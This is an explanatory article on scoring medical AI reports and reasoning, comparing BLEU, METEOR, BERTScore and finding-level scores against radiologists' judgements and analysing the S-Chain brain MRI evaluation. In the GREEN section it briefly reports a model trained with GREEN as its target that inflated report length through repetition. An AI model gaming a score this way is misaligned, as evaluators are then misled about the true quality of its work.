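BERTScore compares vectors instead of matching words. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa encodes each token as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. BERTScore then calculates the cosine similarity of each candidate token's vector with each reference token's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

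- Recall R: for each reference token, take its highest similarity to any candidate token, then average these values.
- Precision P: do the same for each candidate token against the reference.
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is the figure that papers usually report.

BERTScore's matching is called greedy because it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired with another. An optional setting gives rarer words more weight.

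BERTScore should give B much more credit than BLEU does, since "enlarged" and "widening" are close in meaning. But naming the wrong side probably lowers A's score very little, because six of A's seven words have an identical match, and "left" and "right" occur in much the same contexts. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives an example of this problem, in which a translation that put "anger" in place of "happiness" still had a BERTScore of 0.85.

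### Why raw BERTScores are so high

A BERTScore of 0.85 is close to what two unrelated sentences would get. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScores fall in a much narrower range, and they suggest that the geometry of the learned vectors may be the reason. If the vectors for most words point in broadly the same direction, even unrelated words will look similar. Greedy matching presumably raises the scores further, since it counts only each token's best match.

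Their remedy is to rescale the score against a baseline b, the average BERTScore of a million randomly paired sentences from the web:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

The documentation for *PyTorch implementation of BERT score* reports a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759 for the same example texts, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Rescaling makes differences between scores easier to see without changing which of two texts scores higher.

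Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, tested models on MRI scans of the lower spine and reported raw scores. On reports written by experts, all but one of the model versions had an average BERTScore between 0.87 and 0.92, while no model's BLEU-4 exceeded 0.014. One of the models, MAIRA-2, was built for chest X-rays, and its sample report on a spine scan begins by describing clear lungs and a normal heart. MAIRA-2's average BERTScore was 0.897, against 0.916 for the best model. Rescaled with a baseline of 0.83, those scores would be about 0.39 and 0.51.

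Even the best-scoring models did badly when Palau and colleagues asked them which discs were abnormal. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on abnormal and normal discs, was 50–56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What different errors cost

The table below gives scores for eight versions of the sentence about the temporal horn, including the two candidates. METEOR uses the 2005 formula with exact matching only.

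| Model's sentence | Difference from the reference | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slight widening of the left temporal horn | harmless synonym | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| severe widening of the left temporal horn | wrong severity | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| no widening of the left temporal horn | finding denied | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| mild widening of the right temporal horn | wrong side | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
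| mild widening of the temporal horn | side omitted | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| the left temporal horn is slightly enlarged | harmless rewording | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| mild widening of the left temporal horn and a large tumour in the right frontal lobe | invented tumour | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| shrinkage of the left hippocampus | different finding, possibly also true | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The first three rows have identical scores because exact matching penalises a changed word equally whatever replaces it. A synonym list might let METEOR count "slight" as a match, but "severe" and "no" would still score the same.

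BLEU also depends on the position of the changed word. "Mild" comes first in the sentence, so replacing it breaks only one n-gram of each length, while replacing "left", near the middle, breaks up to three. BLEU-4 therefore drops much further for the wrong side than for a denial of the finding, although the denial is at least as serious an error.

The candidate with the invented tumour gets a higher METEOR score than the one with the harmless synonym. METEOR gives precision little weight, so nine extra words lower the score only slightly as long as the candidate covers the whole reference. BLEU penalises the addition heavily because it measures precision.

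Omissions have the opposite pattern. Suppose the expert's description had continued "and shrinkage of the left hippocampus", and the model gave only the part about the horn. Every n-gram in the model's sentence would match, so only the brevity penalty would lower its BLEU score, to 0.42. The METEOR score would be 0.56. Over a whole test set, the brevity penalty can disappear, because BLEU compares total lengths and a few wordy outputs can offset the short ones that omit findings. An omission should lower BERTScore recall, but the missing words still get fairly high similarities to words in the model's output.

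The last row is the most troubling for judging reasoning. Shrinkage of the hippocampus is a good reason to suspect dementia, and the slice may well show it, but the expert mentioned something else. The sentence's score comes entirely from the words "of the left". BERTScore would probably give it a higher score, since both sentences concern neighbouring parts of the brain, but that score would be the same if the hippocampus were normal.

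*ReEvalMed* (2025) starts from what clinicians look for in a report, and includes location, severity and negation among the things a measure should get right. As with Candidates A and B, BLEU-2 scores a serious change in its examples above a harmless one. Moving rib fractures from the left to the right scores 0.71 if "left-sided" counts as one word. Changing "new left retrocardiac opacity" to "new opacity behind the heart on the left side" keeps the meaning but scores 0, because the two phrases share no pair of adjacent words.

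### Tests with deliberate errors

Larger tests suggest that these examples are typical. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 599 sentences about radiology findings, each with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. BLEU-1, which uses single words only, scored the rewrite that kept the meaning higher for 56.4% of the sentences, METEOR for 52.4%, BLEU-2 for 51.3% and BLEU-4 for 48.9%, so none did much better than chance. Ties counted as failures, which may have lowered BLEU-4's result because it often gives short sentences a score of 0.

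Text comparison can avoid this failure. Yang and colleagues' own measure uses a language model to split reports into single findings, and does not match findings that contradict each other. It was right for 597 of the 599.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues rewrote 2,448 full reports with several levels of error. One version turned every abnormal finding into a normal one. A worse version also turned every normal finding into an abnormal one, making every statement false. BLEU-1 scored the worse version higher for 65% of the reports, and METEOR did so for 60%. They attribute this to vocabulary, because the invented abnormalities reuse words from the descriptions of the real ones.

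Palau and colleagues tested BERTScore by editing expert reports according to fixed rules and scoring each edited report against the original. On their scale, an exact copy gets 100 and random words from the reports get 0. Reversing negations lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, and moving findings to the wrong level of the spine lowered it by 5.3%. Harmless paraphrasing also lowered it by 6.6%, and lowered BLEU by 14.2%. The edits changed different numbers of words, so these figures don't directly compare one error with one synonym. Still, a 6% drop doesn't show whether the model used different words or reversed the diagnosis.

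Research outside medicine has reached similar conclusions. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) tested all three measures on translations of emotional text and found that translations with errors that seriously distorted the sentiment did not consistently score low. For translations from Arabic and Spanish, the average gap between sentences with and without such errors was 7 points for METEOR and 8 for BERTScore. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews several earlier studies in which scores stayed relatively high for negated sentences. It attributes the problem partly to BERT, which tended to fill in the same missing word whether or not the sentence contained "not".

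BERTScore can also fail to penalize a wrong number. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" to "eight" slightly raised the score. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the example is weak evidence of how common they are, but a report that miscounts lesions contains the same kind of error.

BERTScore has some advantage over the other two. Zhang and colleagues tested how well each measure separated true paraphrases from false ones, using pairs of questions with swapped words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, BERTScore reached 0.685, METEOR 0.532 and BLEU 0.527.

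### Settings that change the scores

Two papers can report "BLEU" for the same outputs and give different numbers. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, rescored one translation system under several common configurations and found differences of up to 1.8 points out of 100, more than many papers' claimed improvements. The main settings are:

- **Tokenisation and case.** If a model copies the expert's sentence exactly but adds a full stop, and the tokeniser treats "horn." as a different word from "horn", BLEU-4 falls from 1 to 0.81. A capital "M" in "Mild" has the same effect if the scoring is case-sensitive. In *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022), which scores written codes for signs, the same output gets 25.61 with one tokeniser setting and 10.18 with another. An example in *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020)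 moves by more than 15 points under one version of BLEU and nearly 40 under another.
- **Smoothing.** Many programs replace zero counts with small values so that a single sentence doesn't score 0. The sentence about the hippocampus has a BLEU-4 of 0 without smoothing. It gets 0.27 if the missing four-word match counts as half a match, and 0.33 if the program adds one to the counts for pairs and longer phrases.
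- **N-gram order.** Candidate A scores 0.76 on BLEU-2 and 0.49 on BLEU-4, so a paper that just says "BLEU" leaves out something important.
- **Number of references.** Post found that adding a second reference translation raised one system's score from 22.04 to 25.25. Most medical datasets have a single expert description, which makes valid alternative wordings more costly.

Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that does its own tokenisation and prints a short string recording the settings. Papers that score medical reasoning could include that string.

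METEOR has changed since 2005. According to Zhang and colleagues, version 1.5 assigns different weights to content and function words, and to exact, stem, synonym and paraphrase matches. The 0.84 for Candidate A therefore applies only to the original formula. A paper needs to name the version it used and say whether synonym matching was on.

BERTScore depends on the encoder, which of its layers supplies the vectors, how rare words are weighted and whether the scores are rescaled. The software prints a code that records these choices. The choice of precision, recall or F1 also matters. When Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human judgements of twelve image-captioning systems, the correlation was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision.

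### The missing image

Some measures, unlike BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, take the image as an input. *RadRef* (2026) scores a chest X-ray report against the X-ray, and tests whether the image affects the score by pairing each report with another patient's X-ray.

So an expert's mistake becomes part of the standard. If the expert had mistakenly written "right" instead of "left", Candidate A would score 1 on BLEU-4 and almost 1 on METEOR. A correct description based on the slice, "mild widening of the left temporal horn", would score 0.49 on BLEU-4.

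## Checking text scores against clinicians' judgement

Tests with deliberate errors show how text scores can fail, but not how often the scores mislead on ordinary outputs. To find out, researchers ask clinicians to judge a set of texts, then check whether the scores rank those texts in the same order. The medical studies below used radiology reports, which describe everything a radiologist noticed on a scan, so their results apply only partly to reasoning about a single question.

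### Measuring agreement

In the usual design, a radiologist compares a candidate report with a reference report, counts the candidate's errors and marks each one as clinically significant or not. Researchers then compare the error counts with the text scores, usually by Kendall's tau (τ), a rank correlation calculated from every possible pair of candidates. A pair is in the right order if the candidate with the higher score has fewer errors, and in the wrong order if it has more.

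τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose four descriptions of the MRI slice contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors, and their BLEU scores are 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The scores put five of the six pairs in the right order and one pair, the first two descriptions, in the wrong order, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2, so a τ of 0.2 means that 60% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Most studies use τ-b, a version of τ that adjusts for ties. Papers often report good agreement as a negative number, because higher scores should go with fewer errors, but in the figures below a positive number always means agreement.

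### ReXVal and RadCliQ

Many developers of newer scores have relied on ReXVal, a dataset released in 2023. It contains 50 chest X-ray reports, each with four candidate reports, and six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate. The candidates are real reports on other X-rays, not model outputs, and each was picked because it did well on one of four automatic scores.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) compared scores with counts of significant errors, separately for each of the four sets of candidate reports. BERTScore's τ ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. BLEU's was 0.52 on the reports picked by BLEU, but only 0.13 on those picked by RadGraph F1, a score based on clinical terms. A metric's correlation with error counts can therefore be moderate or very weak depending on which reports the radiologists saw.

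RadCliQ, which came out of the same early work, combines BLEU, BERTScore and two clinical scores in a weighted formula to predict how many errors a radiologist would find. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* reports that RadCliQ matched human judgement more closely than any single score. But Baharoon and colleagues found that it did worse than BERTScore alone, with τ between 0.12 and 0.35. Differences in implementation may be part of the reason, since *RadEval* lists RadCliQ among the scores that are hard to replicate.

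### Pooled and within-case agreement

*RadEval* also introduced a larger test using reports written by models. Radiologists counted the errors in 624 candidate reports, three for each of 208 reference texts. The pooled agreement figure compares every candidate with every other, including those for different patients, while the within-case figure compares only the three candidates for the same patient.

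| Score | Pooled τ | Within-case τ |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN (a language model that counts errors) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.03, not significant | 0.16 |
| BLEU | −0.03, not significant | 0.15 |

BLEU and BERTScore had no detectable agreement with the radiologists when pooled, yet within cases they were among the three best scores.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three models describe a nearly normal scan, make 0, 1 and 2 errors, and score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. On a complicated scan, they make 4, 5 and 6 errors and score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Within each scan, reports with fewer errors score higher, so τ is 1. But in all nine pairs that mix the two scans, the report with more errors scores higher, so the pooled τ is (6 − 9) ÷ 15 = −0.2. Scores could plausibly be higher on the complicated scan because long reports share more stock phrases, while short ones often get a BLEU-4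 of 0.

Pooling can also inflate a score's apparent agreement with radiologists. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the findings in each pair of reports without checking whether any were correct. On the *RadEval* data, this count had a pooled τ of 0.26 with radiologists' total error counts, ahead of GREEN at 0.18 and BERTScore at 0.03. A report with more findings has more chances to be wrong, so any measure that tracks length will partly track errors. On a slightly different within-case measure, the count's agreement fell to 0.10.

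Huang and colleagues also found that how a score combines its judgements matters. On a subset of 200 reports, adding up one model's judgements of individual findings gave a τ of 0.32. Turning the same judgements into a proportion, which removes the effect of report length, gave 0.11. BLEU and BERTScore are also proportions or averages, which may partly explain why they do so badly when pooled.

An evaluator comparing two models on the same scans needs a metric with good within-case agreement. Judging whether a BERTScore of 0.88 means that a report is safe requires pooled agreement, which BERTScore doesn't show on this evidence. Even the within-case results are weak, since a τ of 0.16 means ordering roughly 58% of pairs correctly. BLEU's figure is also based on only 89 of the 208 cases, probably because it gave all three candidates the same score in many of the others.

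Agreement with clinicians was even weaker for some types of error. In *RadEval*, the highest within-case τ of any score was 0.07 (BERTScore) for findings in the wrong place and 0.03 for wrong severity, neither significantly different from zero. BLEU and METEOR handled the same types of error badly in the sentence about the temporal horn. Omissions were easier to detect, and two scores that compare lists of diagnostic labels reached a τ of about 0.5 on them.

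### How far clinicians agree with each other

A score can't be expected to match clinicians much better than they match one another. *ReEvalMed* compared the six ReXVal radiologists' counts of significant errors and found that the average correlation between pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the error category. It concludes that a high correlation with these counts isn't enough to show that a score is clinically reliable.

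The ReXVal experts seem to agree poorly on error counts for individual categories, but their total counts are much more consistent. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement of 0.81 between them on the totals. The category figures may be low partly because most reports contain few errors of any one type, so a single disputed error changes the correlation a lot.

Corbière and colleagues found more disagreement over which errors matter. They had a language model rewrite 100 CT reports three times each, with up to seven errors per version, all intended to be clinically significant. Two radiologists read each version. Their agreement was 0.69 on the total number of errors and 0.40 on the number of significant ones, and they rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. A τ of 0.4 against significant errors would therefore be as good as a second radiologist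 on this dataset, though it would be a poor result on some others.

### Harmful changes that score well

*ReEvalMed* also tested the scores on 400 pairs of reports. A language model rewrote each original, changing one aspect such as location, severity or size, and clinicians checked the results. Half of the changes were clinically significant, such as a 3 cm mass becoming 8 cm, and half were harmless. A good score should be lower for the significant changes.

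| Score | Average for significant errors | Average for harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78 | 42 |
| METEOR | 89 | 70 |
| BERTScore | 97 | 93 |
| GREEN | 74 | 75 |

On average, all three text-similarity scores were higher for the pairs with significant errors than for the harmless pairs, and GREEN barely separated the two groups. However, the test's design accounts for some of the gap. The researchers left a lot of unchanged text around the significant errors and cut much of it from the harmless pairs, so that a score could not do well by measuring overall resemblance alone. The averages therefore show that shared wording can outweigh a dangerous error. They don't show that BLEU usually gives worse reports higher scores, and the within-case results from *RadEval* suggest a slight tendency to score better reports higher.

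The company Harrison.ai gives more natural examples in a report on its own radiology model. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, list the scores of seven model outputs next to a clinician's verdict. These are six of them:

| What the reference describes | Model's output | Clinically acceptable | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear and slippage in the neck vertebrae | "Cervical spondylosis" | yes | 0.819 | 0.000 |
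| A shoulder fracture linked to repeated dislocation | "Cannot be determined from this image" | no | 0.819 | 0.000 |
| A damaged hip joint and a destructive bone lesion | a full description of both | yes | 0.899 | 0.102 |
| The same hip and lesion | "Pelvic asymmetry" | no | 0.812 | 0.000 |
| Lung consolidation and a small pleural effusion | a report that finds both | yes | 0.855 | 0.054 |
| The same lungs | a report that denies any effusion | no | 0.843 | 0.048 |

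A refusal to answer and a correct diagnosis both have a BERTScore of 0.82. Unrelated sentences average about 0.83, so this score probably shows only that the output is in English. BLEU can't separate the two either, because the correct diagnosis shares no wording with the longer reference. BERTScore ranks the acceptable output first for both the hip and the lungs, but by only 0.012 for the lungs.

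Harrison.ai chose these cases to promote its own score, and a few examples can't show how common such failures are. The company's automated score also wrongly rejected the seventh output, a thorough report on a neck X-ray, until a language model reviewed the decision.

### Evidence in favour of text similarity

Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*. They built a model that drafts reports on three-dimensional scans of the teeth and jaws. For each case, they collected the model's draft, reports by radiologists at three levels of experience, and versions of the draft edited by radiologists. Specialists with access to the scans then ranked and rated the reports and counted omissions and mistakes.

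Reports with higher scores on BLEU and ROUGE-L (which also measures shared wording) tended to have fewer omissions (correlation 0.45 to 0.48) and, less strongly, fewer incorrect statements (0.32 to 0.36). The dentists and surgeons who would use the reports also tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones (0.53 to 0.56). These are Spearman correlations, which are usually higher than Kendall's τ on the same data, so 0.45 would correspond to a τ of about 0.3. This is still well above any of BLEU's correlations in *RadEval*.

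The mix of writers probably helped BLEU track report quality. BLEU-4 averaged 0.07 for novices and 0.36 for senior radiologists, and novices left out far more. Even a crude score can track differences that large. In long reports, BLEU should also detect omissions better than other errors, since missing findings mean missing phrases and often a shorter text. Differences between current models are likely to be smaller and harder to detect.

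In a counterexample from the same study, the model's drafts had a higher BLEU-4 than the mid-level radiologists' reports (0.30 against 0.23), but specialist radiologists rated the mid-level reports as more clinically useful (2.42 against 2.91, where lower is better). Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's template-like phrasing raised its similarity scores without making its findings more accurate. They consider BLEU and ROUGE-L useful for quick checks of completeness, but not a substitute for expert review.

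### Scoring one finding at a time

Several newer scores split each report into clinical findings and compare those, so that harmless rewording costs less and a reversed finding costs more.

**RadGraph F1** uses a trained model to extract body parts, observations and the relations between them, then measures how many the two reports share. The score depends on the model extracting these correctly from both reports. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives the model's accuracy as about 0.73 to 0.82 and argues that even a perfectly faithful report would therefore score well below 1. But an exact copy of the reference should score 1, since the model would presumably make the same mistakes in both, so the limit must apply to correct reports that are worded differently.

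**GREEN** uses a language model to list the candidate report's errors in six categories, such as missed findings and wrong locations, and to judge which are significant. It converts the result into a single score and describes each error in writing. Using scores as training targets exposes the scores' weaknesses. Corbière and colleagues cite a project in which training with GREEN as the target produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

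**CRIMSON**, from Baharoon and colleagues, adds a weight for how much each abnormality matters, given the patient's age and the reason for the scan. The weight is 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for one that needs action but isn't urgent, 0.25 for one that needs no action, and 0 for one that is expected or harmless. A correctly reported finding gets its full weight w as credit. If the details are wrong, the credit falls to w × w ÷ (w + E), where E is 0.5 times the number of significant mistakes. To get the score, the weights of any invented findings are subtracted from the total credit, and the result is divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference. A further formula keeps negative scores above −1.

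For example, suppose the reference describes a tension pneumothorax, a life-threatening collection of air around the lung (weight 1), and a moderate pleural effusion (weight 0.5). A model that reports only the effusion, and puts it on the wrong side, gets 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25 and scores 0.25 ÷ 1.5 = 0.17. A model that reports only the pneumothorax, correctly, scores 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. A model that reports a normal X-ray scores 0.

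**RadMatch**, from Corbière and colleagues, uses a language model to extract the findings, including normal ones, from each report and pair those that concern the same structure and abnormality. It then compares each pair on ten attributes, such as side, severity and measurement, using fixed rules and the language model. The main result is the number of significant errors, each traceable to particular findings.

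In the MRI example, this method should find no error in "the left temporal horn is slightly enlarged" and a wrong-side error in "mild widening of the right temporal horn", so it would rank the two sentences in the opposite order to BLEU. However, RadMatch would need new worked examples for brain MRI, and CRIMSON's severity rules were written for chest X-rays.

These scores generally agree better with radiologists, though the size of the advantage varies:

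- On ReXVal's significant errors, Baharoon and colleagues report a τ of 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN and 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON. CRIMSON's weighted error count did better, at 0.77 to 0.80.
- On ReXVal's total errors, RadMatch reached 0.79, close to the experts' 0.81.
- On the significant errors in *RadEval*'s data, RadMatch reached 0.52, more than twice the best earlier score. GREEN, which did well on ReXVal, managed only 0.18.

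The developers of each new score ran most of these tests themselves. CRIMSON also passed all 30 cases of a test in which three radiologists had agreed on the right ranking of reports, while GREEN passed 10, BERTScore 6 and BLEU 4. But Baharoon and colleagues designed the test around the principles behind CRIMSON, so its perfect result is weak evidence of how it would perform on other cases. Huang and colleagues tested RadMatch independently, using a different language model. On 200 of the *RadEval* reports, it reached 0.49 for significant errors, compared with 0.26 for their own method. Its lead disappeared within cases, but the 69 comparisons were too few to tell the methods apart.

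When Corbière and colleagues asked the same language model how many significant errors a report contained, without first breaking the report into findings, it agreed with radiologists about as well as the full method did (0.81 against 0.79 on ReXVal's total errors), so that step doesn't explain the agreement. The advantage of the full method is that people can check its decisions. Radiologists who reviewed 60 cases accepted 98.5% of its pairings and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They agreed less often about which errors were significant, accepting 75 of the 100 it had classed that way.

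### The limits of comparing text with text

Finding-level scores still treat the reference as the truth. RadMatch and CRIMSON both count any reported abnormality that the reference doesn't mention as an error. A correct remark about the hippocampus would therefore count against a model if the expert had mentioned only the temporal horn. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that some unsupported claims may be true findings that the radiologist left out.

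The clinicians' judgements often have the same weakness. In ReXVal, in *RadEval*, and in the CT study by Corbière and colleagues, radiologists counted errors by comparing the candidate with the reference text. A high τ on these datasets therefore means that a score agrees with experts about how two texts differ, not that it measures whether a statement is true of the image. The dental study is more informative on this point because its specialists had the scans. Using judge models that take the image as input is another way to avoid the problem.

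### From reports to explanations

*e-ViL* (2021) is a benchmark for models that answer questions about general images and explain their answers in words. Human judges rated explanations from four types of model, and automatic text scores correlated only weakly with the judges' ratings.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) nevertheless used METEOR and BERTScore as stand-ins for human ratings because they had correlated best with those ratings in *e-ViL*, but it warned against reading much into small differences between models. It also scored explanations only when the answer was correct, so a model's average would not reflect its explanations for wrong answers, which are the ones a doctor most needs to recognise as flawed.

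Some of the evidence from reports should apply to medical reasoning with little change. A step such as "mild widening of the left temporal horn" could appear word for word in a report, so the formulas should fail on it in the same ways. The exact correlations are unlikely to transfer, because they already vary a lot between sets of chest X-ray reports.

Inferences are harder to score than findings. An inference such as "This suggests loss of hippocampal tissue" has no counterpart in a list of findings, and two experts could reach the same diagnosis by different valid routes. A score that compares the model's reasoning with one expert's route would penalise a model that took the other, and studies of reports can't show how often this happens. Finding-level methods only pair up findings, so they would also need a way to judge whether one step follows from another.

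Even a score that perfectly matched human ratings of explanations would still be closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. *e-ViL* does not determine whether the explanations reflect how the models reached their answers.

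## Reading the scores together: the S-Chain evaluation

The S-Chain evaluation reports box overlap, text similarity and diagnostic accuracy for the same models on the same brain MRI slices, so it helps show what the scores mean together. Le-Duc and colleagues also gave one model the doctors' boxes and descriptions to see how much its diagnoses improved. The results date from October 2025 and the project page lists no later version, so the models are old, but newer models' scores would be just as hard to interpret.

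### The slices, the doctors and the four steps

The slices come from OASIS, a public collection of brain scans.

| | Slices | Patients | No dementia | Mild dementia | Moderate dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,783 | 55 | 4,628 | 4,755 | 1,400 |
| Test | 1,542 | 9 | 562 | 420 | 560 |

No patient appears in both the training and test sets, so a model can't do well by recognising a brain it has already seen. The mix of diagnoses differs a lot between the two sets. Moderate dementia makes up 13% of the training slices and 36% of the test slices. A model that always answered "no dementia" would be right on 36% of the test slices.

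Three doctors from three institutions chose the clearest slices and added the boxes, short notes and shrinkage scores. They concentrated on areas that Alzheimer's disease often affects, such as the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. An annotation stayed in the dataset if at least two of them agreed on it.

Le-Duc and colleagues report 100% agreement among the annotations they kept, but this follows from their rule for keeping them and counts cases where one doctor dissented. The figure isn't comparable with the IoUs of 0.75 and 0.37 between radiologists on chest X-rays, which included disagreements. The rule probably removed the most ambiguous cases, where a doctor would most want help, so models may score better on S-Chain than they would in a clinic.

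It is also unclear how many slices all three doctors annotated. Le-Duc and colleagues estimate five minutes per slice and 600 hours of doctors' time in total, but at that rate one reading of 12,000 slices would take 1,000 hours, and three readings would take 3,000.

A model trained on S-Chain works through four steps, each with its own score:

| Step | What the model writes | Score |
|---|---|---|
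| 1 | Box coordinates | mIoU |
| 2 | A description of the region | BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore |
| 3 | A shrinkage score | Accuracy against the doctors' score |
| 4 | A diagnosis | Accuracy and F1 |

### Training on doctors' reasoning and on GPT-4.1's

Le-Duc and colleagues trained some models on the diagnosis alone, some on the doctors' four steps, and some on boxes and descriptions that GPT-4.1 had produced. GPT-4.1 received each image with the correct diagnosis and worked back from the diagnosis to the boxes and descriptions. The table gives the results for two medical models of about seven billion parameters each, with all scores out of 100.

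| Model | Source of the training rationales | mIoU | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med | GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 17.9 | 37.8 | 73.7 |
| ExGra-Med | Doctors | 25.3 | 28.4 | 42.4 | 77.7 |
| LLaVA-Med | GPT-4.1 | 4.2 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 73.6 |
| LLaVA-Med | Doctors | 23.3 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 77.4 |

Every score is higher with the doctors' rationales, and ExGra-Med's mIoU is almost six times as high. Training on the doctors' rationales instead of GPT-4.1's raised diagnostic accuracy by only 4 to 5 points, from about 56% to 60.4% for ExGra-Med. A large improvement in box overlap can therefore come with a small improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

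The gain in mIoU is probably real. *MedSIGHT* tested five models not trained on S-Chain, using 100 random images from its test set, and their mIoU ranged from 8.8 to 14.0. ExGra-Med's 25.3 is well above that range, although an average IoU of 0.25 is still poor. Its 4.3 after training on GPT-4.1's boxes is below the range, which suggests that training on those boxes led it to mark the wrong places. Le-Duc and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's boxes were often misplaced or missing.

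The gains in text similarity are harder to interpret, because training on the doctors' notes also teaches a model their wording. The same doctors wrote the training notes and the test references, in the same terse style. One note reads "No atrophy, no widening of the temporal horn of lateral ventricle." For the same slice, GPT-4.1 described an "extra-axial lesion in the left frontal region with mass effect" (a growth pressing on the brain). That description is wrong, perhaps partly because the prompt asked for the features of "this lesion" whether or not there was one. But even a correct description from GPT-4.1 would have lost points for using different phrases from the doctors'.

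The rise in BLEU from 17.9 to 28.4 therefore reflects both better content and closer imitation, in unknown proportions. An evaluator could separate the two by having a language model rewrite the doctors' training notes in GPT-4.1's style, with every finding unchanged, and then training on the rewritten notes. A simpler check would be to use the most common training note as the answer for every test slice and score that. If this got a BLEU of 25, then 28.4 would be unimpressive.

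ExGra-Med's two BERTScores are also hard to interpret. Both are below the average of about 83 that unrelated sentences get with one common setting, so Le-Duc and colleagues presumably used a different encoder or rescaled the scores. A rescaled score of 77.7 is high, but a raw 77.7 from another encoder may be close to what unrelated sentences would get.

The GPT-4.1 rationales also have a weakness that no similarity score measures. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) built training data in a similar way, by showing a model the correct box and asking for a rationale. The paper notes that such a rationale justifies an answer the model already had, so it doesn't show how a model would reach that answer unaided. A medical expert reviewed 2,000 of the paper's rationales and found reasoning errors in 35, all of which had correct boxes. The doctors' notes in S-Chain are more accurate than GPT-4.1's,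 but they also record the doctors' reasons rather than those of the model trained to reproduce them.

Training on the doctors' four steps instead of the diagnosis alone also helped some models more than others. Le-Duc and colleagues summarise the gain as 10–15%, but their detailed results show gains of 13.5 points for MedGemma, 11.0 for ExGra-Med, 8.9 for LLaVA-Med, 4.5 for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.9 for InternVL2.5. The last two are general-purpose models.

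### What happened when the model got correct boxes or descriptions

Le-Duc and colleagues ran several further experiments on ExGra-Med:

| Experiment | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on the diagnosis alone | 49.4% |
| Training on the doctors' four steps | 60.4% |
| The same training, but with boxes from other images | 55.4% |
| The same training, but without boxes | 44.4% |
| Correct box supplied at test time, as coordinates | about 62% |
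| Correct region highlighted on the image | 73% |
| Correct box and description supplied at test time | 99% |

Supplying the correct coordinates added only about 2 points. Boxes mattered far more in *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of scientific questions with marked evidence, where mean IoU and answer accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 across 14 models. Each model's box determined a crop, and a separate model answered from that crop, so a bad box could remove the evidence altogether. ExGra-Med, by contrast, has the whole slice even when its box is bad. The effect of box accuracy on the answer therefore depends on how the system uses the box.

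Highlighting the region on the slice worked much better than giving its coordinates, at 73% against 62%. Le-Duc and colleagues suggest that the model makes little use of coordinates written as numbers, which seems plausible. However, the doctors drew their boxes around signs of disease, so the size and position of a highlighted region may help predict the diagnosis. Training a simple classifier on the coordinates alone would show how much they help.

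#### Why correct descriptions gave 99%

Le-Duc and colleagues conclude that accurate reasoning makes the diagnosis almost trivial, and that a reliable diagnosis depends on the quality of the description. If they are right, many of the model's own descriptions must be seriously wrong, because the model reaches 99% accuracy with the doctors' descriptions but only about 62% when it has the correct box and writes the description itself. On more than a third of slices, then, its own description would be bad enough to make the diagnosis wrong. Readers could not infer a failure rate that high from an average BLEU of 28.4 or METEOR of 42.4.

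Another explanation is that the doctors' descriptions nearly reveal the label. The notes are short and use the vocabulary of the shrinkage scales. If some phrases almost always accompany "moderate dementia" in the training data, the model could have learned which phrase goes with which label.

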